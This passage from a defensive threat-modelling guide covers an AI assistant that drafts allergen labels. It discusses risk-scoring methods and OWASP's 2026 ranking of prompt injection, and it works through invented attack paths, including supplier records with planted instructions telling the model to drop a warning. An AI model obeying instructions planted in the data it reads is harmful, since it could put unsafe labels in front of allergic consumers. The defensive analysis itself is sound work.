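The scales work poorly for the label example. The likelihood score depends on how much an attacker must know about the business and how technically hard the attack is, but not on how many people would want to try it. A planted note would probably score 4, "likely", because the techniques are well known, even if hardly any supplier would risk its contract by using them. The top impact score covers both life-threatening harm and system-wide failure, so one missing sesame warning scores 5, the same as ten thousand missing warnings.

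People also disagree about scores. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research used the same instructions to rate the harm in the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the reviewers were rating harm that had already happened, while a threat modeller has to predict it. Two people on a team should therefore score each threat separately and then compare scores, since a large difference may mean they had different events in mind.

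### Multiplying, or putting impact first

Microsoft thinks multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't work for very large AI systems. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service, so a low likelihood score makes it too easy to dismiss a severe risk. Microsoft would rank threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automated controls, while rare, severe ones may rely on human review and an escalation plan.

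The argument from scale is weak for a small product. If the label assistant drafts 50,000 labels a year, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once in 20 years. Even for a large service, the problem comes partly from measuring likelihood per interaction. An analyst who instead estimates how often a failure will happen per year across the whole service can multiply without hiding those thousands of failures a day.

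Microsoft's point about false comfort applies to products of any size. Estimates are least reliable for rare events, because nobody has seen enough of them, and a busy team has a strong incentive to guess low.

Impact alone still can't rank the label assistant's threats, because almost every serious one ends in the same harm, an allergic reaction. The team could first compare how many people each threat might reach, then use likelihood to rank threats with similar reach. Without some estimate of likelihood, the worst threat anyone could imagine would always rank first, however improbable it was.

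### When votes and incidents disagree

OWASP's 2026 top ten for language-model applications combines expert judgement with records of actual harm. OWASP (2026) credits the list to hundreds of AI security experts. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For the new one, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, its founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. Classifiers then sorted the 6,639 that contained enough detail. A vote by practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

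Prompt injection came first again. On incident counts alone, it would not have made the top ten.

OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it argues that companies fight prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and the count therefore understates the risk. The argument has some merit, because thefts that victims can't see go unreported, and persistent attackers often succeeded in tests that Anthropic published.

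A sceptic could answer that this explanation is almost impossible to disprove. If many incidents would show that prompt injection is dangerous, and few incidents show that companies are defending against it, no incident count could move it from first place. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure is the one entry where votes and incidents fully agree, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). There may be few prompt injection incidents simply because criminals have easier ways to steal. The experts may also have an interest in the result. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at a security company.

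The low count for prompt injection may also come from how incidents were sorted. EchoLeak began with an injected instruction and ended with leaked data, so a classifier could reasonably file it under either heading. If OWASP's classifiers usually filed such incidents by result rather than cause, the count would be lower even if defences had not improved. MIT found that classification can depend on how the instructions are worded. When it asked eight models to sort incidents by legal risk level, four agreed with the human consensus less often than chance. One of the strongest models matched the human level of agreement after the researchers clarified the instructions.

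The formula for combining votes and incident counts could also have changed which threat came first, even with the same weights. Suppose OWASP had averaged the ranks, weighting them 75% and 25%. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh or lower by incidents, would have averaged at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, second on both, would have averaged 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined the votes and counts in some other way.

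Counting blocked attempts as well as successful attacks would help test the defence effect. Until someone does, prompt injection's first place on the list is good evidence that practitioners worry about it, but weak evidence of how often it causes harm. The assistant reads strangers' text all day, so the label team should still plan for prompt injection, but without treating its rank as a probability.

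Misinformation, which here means confident but wrong output, shows the widest gap in the other direction. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Its final rank was seventh, two places higher than in 2025. The mix of databases may explain part of the gap, since a database of AI harms will contain many wrong answers.

Excessive agency rose to third. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the remedy. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be a fair worry about systems designed to repair themselves, but the label assistant isn't one of them, so narrow permissions have little downside.

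### Three paths to a missing warning

In the label assistant's full threat model, the diagram covers the whole system, including the developers' machines and the registry they download from. The team wants to prevent products from going on sale without the allergen warnings they need.

The three paths below each start at a different level, and every number in them is invented.

**Path A, product level.** The team guesses there is a 2% chance each year that a supplier turns hostile and sends 100 records with planted instructions to drop a warning. The model follows the instructions in 5% of the records, and the employee's label check misses 20% of the resulting bad drafts, so each record has a 1% chance of producing a bad label. By the formula for repeated attempts, 100 records have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Multiplying by the 2% chance of such a supplier gives a 1.3% chance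 a year of a bad label by this path.

**Path B, development level.** The coding agent and the developers make 200 package changes a year. One in 10,000 brings in a malicious package, and the team's checks miss half of those. The yearly chance that a malicious package gets through is about 1%.

**Path C, ecosystem level.** There is a 0.5% chance each year that someone corrupts the shared allergen database for every company that uses it. This is a bare guess, because the team can't see how the other companies protect their access.

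| Path | Chance per year | What it could affect | Rank by likelihood | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hostile supplier | 1.3% | Probably one or two labels | 1 | 3 |
| B: malicious package | 1.0% | Every label the assistant drafts, including at companies that bought it | 2 | 2 |
| C: corrupted database | 0.5% | Labels at every company that relies on the database | 3 | 1 |

Ranking by likelihood and ranking by impact give opposite orders. Multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't settle the order, because the result depends on how impact is scored. On a scale from 1 to 5, all three paths would get 5 for impact, since any of them could kill someone, and likelihood alone would decide. If impact is instead the number of wrong labels, say 2, 1,000 and 10,000 for paths A, B and C, the expected yearly totals are about 0.03, 10 and 50, which is the same order as ranking by impact, with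 path C first and path A last.

These are worst cases, and most malicious packages steal credentials and don't alter labels. But the invented totals could change a lot without affecting the order, so the team should make path C its first priority even though it is the least likely.

Much of the work on path C is preparation. The assistant should already follow the more cautious source when the database and a supplier's record disagree, so a false "no" in the database can't remove a warning that the record supports. To protect other companies, the team needs to know whom to call, how to disconnect the assistant from the database, and which entries it has contributed. None of this takes long, so the team can do it in the same month as the controls for the other two paths.

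### What one control changes

The team now adds the coded comparison, which checks each draft against the ingredient list and the ticked allergens before the employee sees it. Suppose the comparison and the employee together miss 2% of bad drafts instead of 20%.

Each hostile record now has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad label, and 100 such records have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one. Path A's likelihood falls from 1.3% to 0.19% a year, so it goes from the most likely of the three paths to the least likely. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year falls from about 2.7% to 1.7%. Further work on path A could lower that by at most 0.19 percentage points.

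The comparison still relies on the tick-boxes, so a hostile supplier who finds that notes no longer work can falsely tick "no" instead. The drop to 0.19% applies only to planted notes, so the overall risk from dishonest suppliers falls by less.

The team could also stop using all of a supplier's records as soon as the employee catches the first bad draft. In the original version of path A, the employee catches about four bad drafts for every one that gets through, so this rule would cut the chance that a bad label gets out from 63% to about 20%. Path A would fall to 0.4% without any new software. The rule works only if the employee reports the draft as a possible attack. If the employee just corrects it, the supplier gets another 99 attempts.

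### How much the ranking depends on guesses

Paths A and B are so close that their order means very little. If the team made 255 package changes a year instead of 200, the two paths would tie. The table changes one of the original guesses at a time, without the new control.

| Guess | Range tried | Resulting chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier turns hostile | 0.5% to 5% | Path A: 0.3% to 3.2% |
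| The model obeys a planted note | 1% to 20% | Path A: 0.4% to 2.0% |
| The employee misses a bad draft | 5% to 50% | Path A: 0.4% to 1.8% |
| A package change is malicious | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Path B: 0.1% to 9.5% |
| Someone corrupts the database | 0.1% to 2% | Path C: 0.1% to 2% |

Any of the three paths could be the most likely. The impact ranking doesn't change, because it depends on what each component can reach, which the team can mostly read from the diagram. This seems a better reason for a small company to rank by impact first than the argument from scale.

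The calculation for path A also assumes that the model's responses to the 100 records are independent. If the supplier uses the same wording every time, the model might obey all of them or none. If it obeyed them all, at least one bad label would almost certainly get past the employee. So if there is a 5% chance that it obeys them all, the chance of a bad label is also 5%, instead of 63%. The figure for path A then falls to 0.1% a year, which is lower than any of the changes in the table would make it.

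The team can replace some guesses with measurements. It can send the assistant test records with planted notes and count how often the model follows them. It can also count how many of the deliberately wrong drafts in the employee's queue the employee fails to catch. It can't measure how many suppliers will turn hostile, so arguing over whether the figure is 2% or 3% would waste time.

### The threat with no attacker

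All three paths begin with an attack, but the model can also leave out an allergen by mistake. Suppose this happens once in 100,000 drafts. With 50,000 drafts a year and an employee who misses 20% of bad ones, there is about a 10% chance each year that at least one wrong label reaches the shops. That is more than seven times the figure for path A, even though the invented error rate is very low.

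The coded comparison reduces this to about 1%, if it works as well on mistakes as on planted notes. That is a much bigger reduction than it achieves against the hostile supplier, and is enough reason by itself to build it. Mistakes are the most likely cause of a missing warning, and a team that modelled only attackers would have left them out. The incident data behind OWASP's list is consistent with this, since wrong output ranked far higher in it than practitioners expected.

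### Owners and review triggers

The developers in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted clear ownership and a link to their usual task list. Each threat therefore needs a named person who can change whatever might fail, and an event that prompts the team to review that row.

| Threat | Main response | Owner | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted shared database | Follow the more cautious source; rehearse disconnecting | Operations manager | Another company gains write access, or an entry conflicts with a supplier's record |
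| Malicious package | Approved registry, waiting period, isolated machine | Lead developer | The coding agent changes, or someone asks for an exception |
| Planted note | Coded comparison; suspend the supplier after the first bad draft | Lead developer | The model, the prompt or the supplier form changes |
| False tick-box | Random laboratory tests, especially of new suppliers | Purchasing manager | A test fails, or a supplier changes its production line |
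| Model error | Coded comparison; old recipes with known labels as tests | Head of labelling | The model changes, or the employee misses a deliberately wrong draft |

The lead developer owns two rows, which is realistic for a small team but risky during a holiday, so each row also needs a deputy. The owner should record the guesses behind the ranking and the date the team made them. At the next review, the team can see which guesses it has replaced with measurements.

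Some changes outside the company, such as a new kind of attack or an unannounced model update by the developer, set off none of these triggers. Microsoft advises reviewing a threat model often. For the label team, a scheduled review every three months would be reasonable, with the first hour spent on what has changed since the last diagram.
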